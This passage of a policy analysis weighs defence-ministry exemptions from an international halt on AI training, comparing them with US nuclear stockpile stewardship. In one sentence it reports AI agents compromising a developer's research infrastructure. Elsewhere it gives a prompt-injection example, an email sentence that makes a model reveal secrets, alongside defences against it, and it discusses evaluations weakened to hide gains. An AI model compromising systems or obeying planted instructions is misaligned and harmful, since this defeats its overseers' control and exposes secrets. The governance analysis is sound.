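Staff are the hardest part of an exempt project to keep separate from a contractor's commercial work. The ministry could require a separate team and bar its members from commercial model work for two years after they leave the project. But they will remember what worked, and the bar may be enforceable only while they stay with the company. California, where several leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Good researchers might also turn down a job with this condition.

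Training methods can spread without anybody changing jobs. If algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, a civilian training run at the limit that used methods from an exempt project two years ahead would outperform a run five times its size that used the old methods. A contract could give the government ownership of the methods and forbid the company to use them elsewhere. American procurement rules normally let contractors keep title to their inventions, so the ministry would have to negotiate for these terms. It would also struggle to prove a breach, because a useful method may be a single idea that the company's civilian team could have thought of independently.

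Synthetic data is text or other material generated by one model and used to train another. A company could use good examples from an exempt model to improve a smaller model without exceeding the limit. The contract could forbid this and require the company to log everything the exempt model produces. But generated text has no reliable mark of its origin, and the ministry's staff will send it to other offices and contractors, which the clause does not bind.

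A contract would most obviously require the contractor to keep model weights on government machines, delete any other copies when the contract ends and get approval for any new user. But nobody can prove that every other copy has been deleted, because a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The ministry might also approve a commercial release to keep a valuable contractor in business, unless another body holds the power to approve.

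Chips are easier to count. The government can own them, record their serial numbers and take them back or destroy them when the work ends. The EAR already requires contractors that ship government-furnished equipment abroad under the exception to label it as government property that may not enter local trade. But the government can take chips back only if it owns them. The plan in the January memorandum is to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI. A ministry that rents computing time from a company has no chips to take back. The company could build enough capacity for the ministry's largest runs, charge the ministry for it and still have the chips when the halt ended.

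## How far an exempt programme could advance AI

The speed of an exempt programme would depend on how many chips it could use, how long it ran them and how much its researchers improved the training methods. Public data allow a fair estimate of the number of chips. Improvements in training methods are much harder to estimate, and they affect the programme's speed more.

### The chips governments have

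According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the public sector's share of the world's AI supercomputing performance fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80. Companies publish less about their machines than public owners do, so the real shift may be larger. A classified military machine would probably be missing from the data too.

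The biggest American government computing project on record is a pair of machines that the Energy Department announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. Verdict, a business news site, gives their combined speed as 2,200 exaflops (2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second) and reports that Nvidia and Oracle designed them to train large frontier models. That is 20 quadrillion operations a second per chip, presumably with Blackwell's fastest and least precise arithmetic. At the 8-bit precision that developers use for training, the two machines would equal roughly 275,000 H100s. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, cautions that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be located.

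The Pentagon also wants its own chips, and has requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in fiscal year 2027 (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). DefenseScoop quotes budget documents that describe hardened data centres at several sites, cleared for intelligence work. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers a separate request for computing that the government would own outright. If a secure data centre cost $40,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building, $29.5 billion would pay for about 740,000 H100-equivalents. Congress could reduce or refuse either request.

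Companies have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of them. The Argonne machines would therefore equal less than 2 per cent of the world total, but at least a fifth of the average for those three developers.

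No comparable public figure exists for the Chinese state. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips sold to companies based in China, but it does not show how many the government owns, and it leaves out smuggled chips.

### From chips to training runs

The compute of a training run is a simple product:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 peaks at about 1,980 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit, which is generous for a large run, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days. At 30 per cent, they take 195 days.

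The defence ministry that wants a model that takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train could therefore train it in six days instead of twelve by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Some models that anyone can download took at least as much computation to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴.

Frontier models use much more computation, though developers seldom publish the figures. Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, among the largest models of 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs have since grown 4.5-fold in a year, roughly the recent trend, they passed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP during 2026. A ministry with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about seven years for such a run, but the Argonne machines could finish it in a little over three months. A government that builds what it has already announced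 could therefore train frontier models without borrowing any chips.

### Progress inside a five-year halt

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the evaluation group METR, defines growth in effective compute by comparing an older model with a newer one. The growth is the factor by which a team would have had to multiply the older model's compute to match the newer model while still using the older methods, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale.

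Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 13.5-fold. A halt begins, and an exempt programme keeps the chips it has. Its training compute stops growing. Its researchers still find better methods, but at half the usual rate, because most of the field has stopped work and they can no longer borrow from it. Since growth compounds, the right comparison is between logarithms:

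0.5 × ln 3 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 0.55 / 2.60 ≈ 0.21

The programme advances at about 21 per cent of the normal rate, so it makes about one year of normal progress during a five-year halt. Its effective compute grows 15.6-fold over the five years, slightly more than in one normal year before the halt.

The threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain, but changing it does not affect the result very much. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Eight months corresponds to a 2.8-fold improvement a year. At fourteen months, the improvement is 1.8-fold a year, and the exempt programme would make 0.7 years of normal progress during the halt. At five months, the figures are 5.3-fold and 1.3 years. Faster algorithmic progress speeds up both the exempt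 programme and the normal rate, so much of the change cancels out.

A programme with a fixed number of chips can also do a larger training run by using them for longer. In a whole year the Argonne machines could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly four times the frontier run estimated above. One such run would be worth about half a year of normal progress, even without better methods. A programme can lengthen its runs this way only once or twice, since few managers will wait three years for a model.

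### When AI does the research

The half in the formula is a guess about human researchers, who by late 2026 were no longer doing all the work. Over eleven weeks between August and October, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company was improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

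Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's own figures also support this. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the work its researchers hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, and those interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment.

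METR found a similar weakness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on open-ended tasks as well as coding. The models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An exempt programme would therefore still need some people with good ideas about what to try.

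Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that for overall progress to have doubled in speed, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before, because training compute at Anthropic has not sped up to match. If the figure is 2.5 and an exempt programme keeps half of that pace, the programme advances at 53 per cent of the old normal rate. A five-year halt then contains 2.6 years of progress at the old rate, or 1.6 years at the faster pace of 2026. In negotiations, a rival worried about an absolute level of capability should use the first number, and one worried about how much the halt slows progress should use the second.

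A fixed-hardware programme might not achieve even half the 2026 pace, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a programme that had all the usual chips for experiments but only 28 per cent of the usual researchers would make half the usual progress. If AI made each researcher ten times as productive, which is Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic, the programme would make 1.8 times the usual progress despite its small staff.

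Tadepalli's main point implies that an exempt programme would speed up less than a company that can buy more chips. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that AI itself would then account for less than half of the acceleration. A programme with a fixed stock of chips would get only AI's share. If AI had raised the pace of algorithmic progress 1.75-fold instead of 2.5-fold, and the programme kept half of that, it would make 1.8 years' worth of normal progress in the five years.

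The agents need chips too. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that pays for 50 of them around the clock. A thousand researchers working this way would occupy up to 50,000 chips, nearly a fifth of the Argonne machines' capacity. List prices include a profit, so the real number is lower. With a fixed stock of chips, every agent leaves fewer for experiments and the next large training run.

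The main disagreement is whether progress could keep accelerating under those conditions. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. Anthropic's doubling happened without a visible shortage of compute, which Davidson takes as evidence against the view that compute limits progress from the start. Compute could still become the bottleneck later. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, and a programme that cannot enlarge its training runs would never discover them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

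METR studied a company that was buying chips quickly, so its finding is weak evidence about one that could not. Cotra also points out that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Developers normally make up for this by adding people and chips. An exempt programme that could add neither would progress more slowly each year unless its AI improved fast enough to compensate.

### Money, staff and borrowed chips

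Customers pay for much of today's AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth in frontier companies' revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, annualised, in 2026, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. Under a halt, companies could keep selling access to existing models, but investors would have little reason to finance a bigger training cluster, so the exempt programme would need public money to grow. No defence ministry's budget grows 4.5-fold a year for long, so it is reasonable to assume that the programme's own stock of chips would stay fixed or grow slowly.

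A halt could make an exempt programme easier or harder to staff. The programme would be the only legal employer for people who want to train frontier models, and companies working under contract could supply whole teams. But many researchers would refuse military work, and some could not get a security clearance. The number of staff may also matter less than it used to. When OpenAI surveyed 101 of its people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of the team, in a hypothetical trade, for three months' access to frontier agents. This suggests that a small programme with the best models could do better than a large one without them.

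Idle private chips could throw the estimate off more than new purchases could. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from such companies. A ministry could therefore take over the leases when the developers no longer needed them. If the American programme went from 275,000 H100-equivalents to 4 million, roughly the upper limit for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, its training runs could grow 14.5-fold. That one increase would add the equivalent of a year of normal progress, as much as five years of research adds in the basic calculation.

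The chips would probably not sit idle for long under a halt. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure systems, and the chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59 per cent within a week. Work on other models absorbed about 85 per cent of the reduction, according to an earlier OpenAI report, published in September. This evidence covers only one company over one week, and its researchers had other models to train, whereas civilian demand under a halt would come mainly from people using existing models. If that demand left chips unused, cloud companies would look for other customers, and an exempt ministry could legally take as much capacity as it could pay for.

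At that point the exemption would come close to replacing the halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats a worldwide halt and a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI, as alternative futures. An exemption with no limit on borrowed chips would allow both at once, and the halt would remove the project's civilian competitors.

### The effect of secrecy

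Secrecy would slow an exempt programme somewhat, because the programme would lose the help of outside researchers and have to work under security restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then brought the service back with heavy restrictions. Its compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. This episode is only a loose guide, because part of the fall came from a deliberate two-week pause and a classified laboratory would design its work around such restrictions from the beginning.

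Secrecy has a larger effect on what other governments believe about the programme's progress. METR had a company's cooperation, internal data and about fifteen interviews, and its interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A foreign intelligence service watching a classified programme would have much less evidence. It could learn about the hardware quite well from traces of chips and electricity use, but still have almost no idea how fast the models were improving, because better training methods leave no such traces.

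### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how much normal progress could be made during a five-year halt under different assumptions. Normal progress means progress at the earlier rate, with training compute growing 4.5-fold and algorithms improving 3-fold a year. The last two rows are invented cases that show what happens if the pace of research changes during the halt.

| Exempt programme | Years of normal progress in five years |
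|---|---|
| Fixed chips, half the usual algorithmic progress | 1.1 |
| Fixed chips, all the usual algorithmic progress | 2.1 |
| Half the usual algorithmic progress, chips double every year | 2.4 |
| Half the usual algorithmic progress, one step from 275,000 to 4 million H100-equivalents | 2.1 |
| Fixed chips, half of an algorithmic pace 2.5 times the usual | 2.6 |
| Fixed chips, algorithmic progress starts at half the usual pace and slows by a third every year | 0.5 |
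| Fixed chips, algorithmic progress starts at half the usual pace and doubles every year | 6.5 |

Most plausible changes to chips or staff move the estimate from about one year to between two and two and a half. Depending on whether research speeds up or slows down, the estimate ranges from half a year to more than six. A programme whose research speeds up and one whose research slows down could start the halt with the same chips and staff, and a hardware register would show no difference between them even in the fifth year.

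Chips still affect which of the two cases comes about, because agents and experiments both run on them. If Tadepalli's formula is right, a programme with a tenth of the usual research compute would need more than six times the usual labour to keep the usual pace, and AI labour also requires chips. If Davidson's worry about scale is also right, small training runs would slow research further. But if AI agents came to need much less compute, the same chips could support far more research, and an estimate of the programme's research capacity made when the halt began would soon be too low.

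## Nuclear weapons research without test explosions as a model for permitted AI work

A halt could let a defence ministry maintain its existing AI models while forbidding it to train better ones. American nuclear weapons laboratories have worked under a similar rule since 1992. They simulate, dismantle and repair warheads but do not explode them. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since then, which makes the rule an attractive model. But the same laboratories are designing new warheads, so it is less clear that the rule stopped their abilities from advancing.

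### Tiny explosions in the first moratorium

The United States voluntarily stopped testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union joined after two more tests in November. Nobody had settled how small an explosion had to be not to count as a test. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons design laboratory, soon needed to know this limit.

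A warhead contains conventional explosive packed around uranium or plutonium. If a fire or a crash sets off the explosive at a single point, there should be no nuclear explosion. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers found through calculations that whether this held seemed to depend critically on where the detonation began, so four types of weapon that had entered service the year before might be unsafe. The computers of the time could not settle the question, and the moratorium ruled out the usual test.

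Los Alamos proposed to remove most of the nuclear material from a warhead and detonate the rest underground. In each later shot the crew would add a little more material, until they could just detect a chain reaction. Physicists call these shots hydronuclear experiments. President Eisenhower approved them in December 1959, after the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission assured him that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The message to Los Alamos said that this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". The government did not announce the experiments, but planned to have an announcement ready in case it needed one.

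Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments, starting in January 1960. The largest released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of TNT, tens of millions of times less than the Hiroshima bomb. They were well worth doing. In 1966 an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt say a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely if the laboratory had not modified that type of bomb.

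The exemption was narrow, with a fixed limit, a stated purpose and the president's personal approval. Los Alamos stayed under the limit, but the exemption still grew. Once the laboratory had answered the most urgent safety questions, it used the same method to measure how nuclear metals behave under pressure. In the late 1970s, while negotiating a permanent test ban, the Carter administration decided that experiments of up to 100 pounds should remain legal, a hundred times Eisenhower's limit. Most of the officials involved had never heard of the 1960 experiments.

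The safety work also rebuilt a testing team. Within a year of the moratorium's start, much of Los Alamos's testing staff had moved to other work, and the laboratory had to recruit new people for the hydronuclear shots. Their experience proved useful when the Soviet Union abruptly resumed full-scale tests on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed. A Soviet official who had learned of the programme could reasonably have called it preparation for testing, even though its purpose was safety.

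### What the laboratories kept under a ban

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous testing programme, which moved underground. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) lists 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992, most of them after the treaty.

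The 1992 law that created the current moratorium banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, which lifted the ban. The moratorium now depends on each president's choice to continue it.

In August 1995 President Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. He turned down a Pentagon request to keep testing at up to 500 tonnes of TNT, according to The Independent. In return the laboratories got a set of guarantees, which Clinton outlined in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995). The full text, in the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997), lists six:

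- a stewardship programme to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable;
- modern laboratories, with enough "theoretical and exploratory" research to attract and keep good scientists;
- the basic ability to resume testing;
- research on monitoring the treaty;
- better intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes;
- readiness to withdraw if the government could no longer certify a type of weapon it considered critical.

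Only the first of these is maintenance in the ordinary sense. If a halt on AI training included equivalents of all six, a defence ministry would have a laboratory working on new methods, a training cluster on standby and a ready-made justification for withdrawing from the halt.

The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48 despite the guarantees. The treaty has never entered into force, but the laboratories kept their programme. Negotiators of a halt could avoid this by having any such concessions take effect only after the state ratifies.

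### How stockpile stewardship works

Stockpile stewardship has to establish whether a warhead built decades ago would still work, because its materials deteriorate. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, decays by about 5.5 per cent each year, plastics become brittle, and plutonium's own radiation slowly damages it.

If technicians take a warhead apart for a routine inspection and find a corroded part, engineers measure the corrosion and test similar parts. Physicists may then shock a small amount of plutonium with high explosive in a Nevada tunnel to see how it behaves, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these subcritical experiments by August 2025, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, wants to do three a year by the end of the decade. To study conditions closer to those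 in a hydrogen bomb, physicists use the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen until it fuses.

The measurements go into computer codes that simulate the whole explosion. Physicists check the codes against records of real tests. The Department of Energy (2022) includes a reanalysis of the underground-test archive in its 25-year record of the simulation programme, so physicists evidently still had more to learn from the old data.

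Finally the laboratories compare two quantities. The margin, M, is the amount by which the weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs. U is the uncertainty in that estimate. They want

M / U > 1

with some room to spare. Say the primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of the weapon, should yield 10 units and has to yield at least 7, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The ratio is 2. If corrosion lowers the expected yield to 8.5 and raises the uncertainty to 2, the ratio drops to 0.75, and the laboratory has to replace the part or admit that it cannot vouch for the weapon. (These numbers are invented.)

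Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces report on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that the agency also conducts more than 1,000 tests a year on all kinds of components in the stockpile. At the same hearing (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy and National Nuclear Security*, 2026), Senator Jack Reed said that the agency and the laboratories had found for 25 consecutive years that there was no technical need for a test explosion.

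The line between an experiment and an explosion depends partly on how governments define it. In 2025 one shot at the National Ignition Facility released a record 8.6 megajoules, equivalent to about 4.5 pounds of TNT. That is eleven times the energy of the largest Los Alamos hydronuclear experiment and well over Eisenhower's one-pound limit. Yet the United States considers laser fusion legal under the test ban. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that, for the five main nuclear powers, whether the treaty bans a test depends on whether it produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction rather than how much energy it releases.

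### Money and computers

The weapons programme that began as a substitute for nuclear testing has not become cheaper as the stockpile has shrunk. At the end of the 1990s it cost about $4.5 billion a year, perhaps $9 billion in today's money, and maintained roughly 11,000 warheads. The stockpile has since fallen below 4,000, but the NNSA has requested $27.44 billion for weapons in fiscal year 2027, including $4.57 billion for research, technology and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Much of the increase would pay for new production plants, and a House committee wants to give the agency 17 per cent less in total than it requested.

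The programme's computers have improved far more than its budget. In 1996 its first supercomputer, ASCI Red, became the first machine to perform a trillion calculations a second, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing* (2024). El Capitan came online in 2025 with more than two million times that speed, according to Livermore Computing, which runs it. The speed of the programme's best machine has therefore doubled about every seventeen months, on average, for 29 years.

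El Capitan would be a problem for a halt on AI training. It contains about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At half their peak speed, they could finish the defence ministry's training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations in less than three days. A halt that lets the United States keep simulating warheads would also leave it with a machine that can train models far above the limit, and somebody would have to check what the machine is computing. The weapons laboratories would probably also be among the first to ask for an exemption. Williams told the senators that the laboratories have used AI since 2017 and that the NNSA would spend about $600 million on it this year.

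### Keeping old weapons and designing new ones

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, concluded in 1995 that the United States could keep high confidence in its existing weapons without test explosions. It saw little value in tests too small to start the fusion reaction that boosts the first stage of a modern weapon. In 2009 it reported that current methods could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades with no anticipated loss of confidence. The US National Academies reached similar conclusions in 2002 and 2012, provided that the government kept paying for the work. In 2012 they added that a country new to modern hydrogen bombs would need tests of several kilotons to be confident that they worked, and that monitors would probably detect such tests.

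These reviews are much less reassuring about new designs. A code that matches old tests becomes less reliable as a design departs from the weapons tested. In the 2000s the NNSA proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which it meant to certify without a test explosion. JASON found in 2007 that certification was not yet assured, and Congress later stopped funding the project. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts still worry that new warheads will lead to demands for new tests.

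Even so, designers can do a good deal by rearranging what earlier tests covered. In 1997 the United States fielded the B61-11, an existing bomb in a hardened case that lets it penetrate the ground before exploding. This new military capability needed no nuclear test. The W93, a submarine warhead in development, is also supposed to use nuclear designs that the United States has already tested. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, finds hints of three novel weapons in the 2027 budget request, which also includes $499 million for an office that would speed up new designs. A defence bill before Congress would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

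The officials in charge describe this as a change of mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the senators that after the Cold War the country maintained a safe stockpile but "lost our mojo a bit" in designing new weapons. Williams called stewardship a tremendous success and said its computers would now let the laboratories go faster. Both have an interest in a bigger programme, but the budget supports their account. Stewardship seems to have preserved the country's ability to design weapons for three decades and then made that ability easier to expand, within the range of designs that could be validated with data from old tests.

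India refused to sign the nuclear test ban in 1996, partly because the nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons in laboratories. It tested its own weapons in 1998. A state with no AI laboratory might object to a halt on the same grounds.

### The order to resume testing

In October 2025, minutes before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* (2025) reported that the order puzzled the NNSA, the agency that would have to carry out any tests. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he understood it to mean tests of weapon systems with "noncritical explosions" (Fortune, 2025). Moscow warned that it would test if the United States did, according to Arab News' *As fallout from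 Trump's nuke test order spreads* (2025).

CNN's sources said Wright, Williams and officials from the laboratories planned to talk the president out of nuclear explosions. One source estimated that getting useful data would take at least 36 months, though the government could "make the ground shake" sooner as a political signal. The Energy Department publicly denied that its officials were trying to dissuade anyone.

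In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. NNSA (2026) describes it as a "decoupled" explosion, meaning one set off inside a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. The Arms Control Association counters that data from the international monitoring network are inconclusive. Inspectors could help settle the question, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force.

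As of October 2026, the United States had not resumed nuclear test explosions. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) reported that the 2027 budget request had no line for one. In May, Wright told senators that reliability did not require explosive testing, but that the president might have other reasons to test. In September, the NNSA set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests. American and Chinese officials were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea that came from China, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026).

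This episode is the best argument for giving a military laboratory some permitted work. The people who would have carried out the tests could tell the president that the tests were unnecessary. They also had a selfish reason to prefer the moratorium. The United States has more test data and better computers than its rivals, and experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that a new round of testing would let other countries catch up. An AI laboratory might take the same view if it believed that a halt protected its lead. But its scientists would find it harder to say that they had nothing to gain from the forbidden training, since a bigger run would usually give them a better model.

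### Which AI work counts as maintenance

Unlike a warhead, an intact copy of an AI model's weights does not deteriorate with age. But the model's knowledge goes out of date, attackers find new ways to manipulate it, the chips it runs on fail, and the people who understand it leave. Maintenance would mean compensating for those changes without making the model more capable than it was when the halt began.

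| Activity | Effect on capability | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Running old models | Maintains it, unless the models do AI research | Keeping existing warheads in service |
| Security repair | Maintains it | Fixing the safety fault of 1959 |
| Evaluation | Maintains it | Inspection and yearly certification |
| Fine-tuning | Maintains or raises it, depending on the data and the method | Modifying a tested warhead |
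| Algorithm research | Raises it | Exploratory weapons research |
| Small-scale training | Raises it when it guides larger runs | Low-yield tests |
| Keeping teams and data centres ready | Maintains it, but shortens a breakout | Readiness to resume testing |

The MIRI draft permits running an old model. Users can get better results from it by giving it better tools or more computing time for each problem, much as physicists learn more from old test records with each new computer. These improvements are probably compatible with a halt, but a rule that permits running models should expressly exclude using them to do AI research.

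Security repair has the strongest claim to an exemption. Suppose an intelligence service discovers that a sentence planted in an intercepted email can make its model reveal secrets. Its engineers can filter what goes into the model, return to an earlier version that lacks the fault, or train the model on examples of the attack. A common rule of thumb gives the cost of the training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

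A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of examples takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the 10²² at which the MIRI draft requires a report. The 5 × 10²² operations that the ministry wants to use for fine-tuning on its archives would train the same model on about 17 billion tokens. A security repair should rarely need close to that many.

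However, the amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to its effect. Adding last year's events to a model's knowledge is maintenance and teaching it to reason better is an improvement, but the improvement may take less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, turned its V3 model into the much stronger reasoner R1 with about $294,000 of computing, roughly 5 per cent of the cost of training V3. It mainly used reinforcement learning, so a maintenance rule could forbid that method for general skills while allowing small amounts of ordinary fine-tuning on new documents.

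Somebody would also have to compare the model's abilities before and after each change. Evaluation does not change the weights, so a halt should allow plenty of it. But weapons laboratories certify that a warhead has not become worse, whereas a ministry would have to certify that its model had not become better. A laboratory may get money to repair a fault it reports, but a ministry that reports an improvement may have to give up the improved model. The ministry therefore has a reason to choose easy tests or make little effort to elicit the model's full abilities. Outside testers would be more credible, though they could not share their automatic tests too freely, because a good scoring method can also be used to train models by reinforcement learning.

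Nuclear test readiness would be hard to copy safely for AI training. The United States aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, and it has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010. The 2012 National Academies study found that environmental, health and safety rules account for more of the delay than technical preparation does. The delay would give other countries time to respond. An AI data centre on standby could start the ministry's large run the same day and finish it in twelve days. An agreement that allowed a reserve of chips might therefore have to create a delay, for instance by requiring the state to store the chips apart from the switches and cables that join them into a cluster.

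Keeping a team ready is also difficult. Los Alamos lost much of its testing expertise in less than a year, and AI engineers who never train a large model would probably lose their skills at least as fast. The ministry would then ask for practice runs, which would be reasonable from its point of view, but the other parties would see a rival rehearsing a breakout.

### Why training is not like simulation

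A simulated nuclear explosion produces only a prediction. To cause a real explosion, a country still has to build a device and detonate it, and sensors around the world may detect the blast. Training an AI model is also a computation, but it produces the model that a halt forbids. A ministry that calls a training run research, safety work or practice still has the model when the run ends, and can copy the weights to another site the same day. The closest AI equivalent of a simulated explosion would be a forecast of what a larger model could do, made without training it.

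Developers already make such forecasts by training small models, which reveal much more about large ones than small nuclear tests do about large weapons. The boosting reaction in a modern primary begins only after considerable fission, so a hydronuclear shot never reaches it. Thorn and Westervelt therefore judged that such experiments could contribute "essentially nothing" to new boosted designs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of the model's errors, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. At the same ratio, runs just below 10²² operations, which the MIRI draft does not require anyone to report, could guide the design of a model trained with almost 10²⁶.

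The forecasts are less accurate for particular skills than for overall error, and some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. A ministry could still settle many of the design choices for a forbidden model while staying within the rules. An exemption for "small experiments" would therefore allow considerably more progress in AI than it did in nuclear weapons.

The test ban also has a natural threshold, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or it does not, yet governments still disagree about whether China and Russia have crossed it. Training compute rises smoothly from a hobbyist's project to a frontier model, with no such threshold at 10²⁴ operations. Any limit on permitted AI work is therefore a number that officials chose, and later officials can change it, as the Carter administration did when it raised its limit from one pound to a hundred.

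Research is the other weak point in the comparison. After three decades of simulation on ever faster computers, American weapons designers still depend on old test data. But if AI methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a fine-tuning run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ operations would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations with the original methods. A ministry could stay within a fixed compute limit, call all its work maintenance and still end up with a model that the halt was meant to prevent.

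Banning all research would be too strict, because engineers sometimes need to understand a fault before they can repair it. A more workable rule would separate the use of known methods from the search for new ones. The MIRI draft already confines medium-sized runs to a list of approved techniques. A ministry could use anything on that list to repair its models but could not develop additions to it, much as warhead designers now work from designs that old tests have covered. Studies of how a model works internally would be borderline, since they can expose a security fault and also suggest a better way to train.

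Under this rule the ministry could keep its analysts' model running and repair it when attackers found a weakness. It would have to do less fine-tuning on its archives, or let outsiders confirm that the model had learned new facts but no new general skills. It could not train the larger model.

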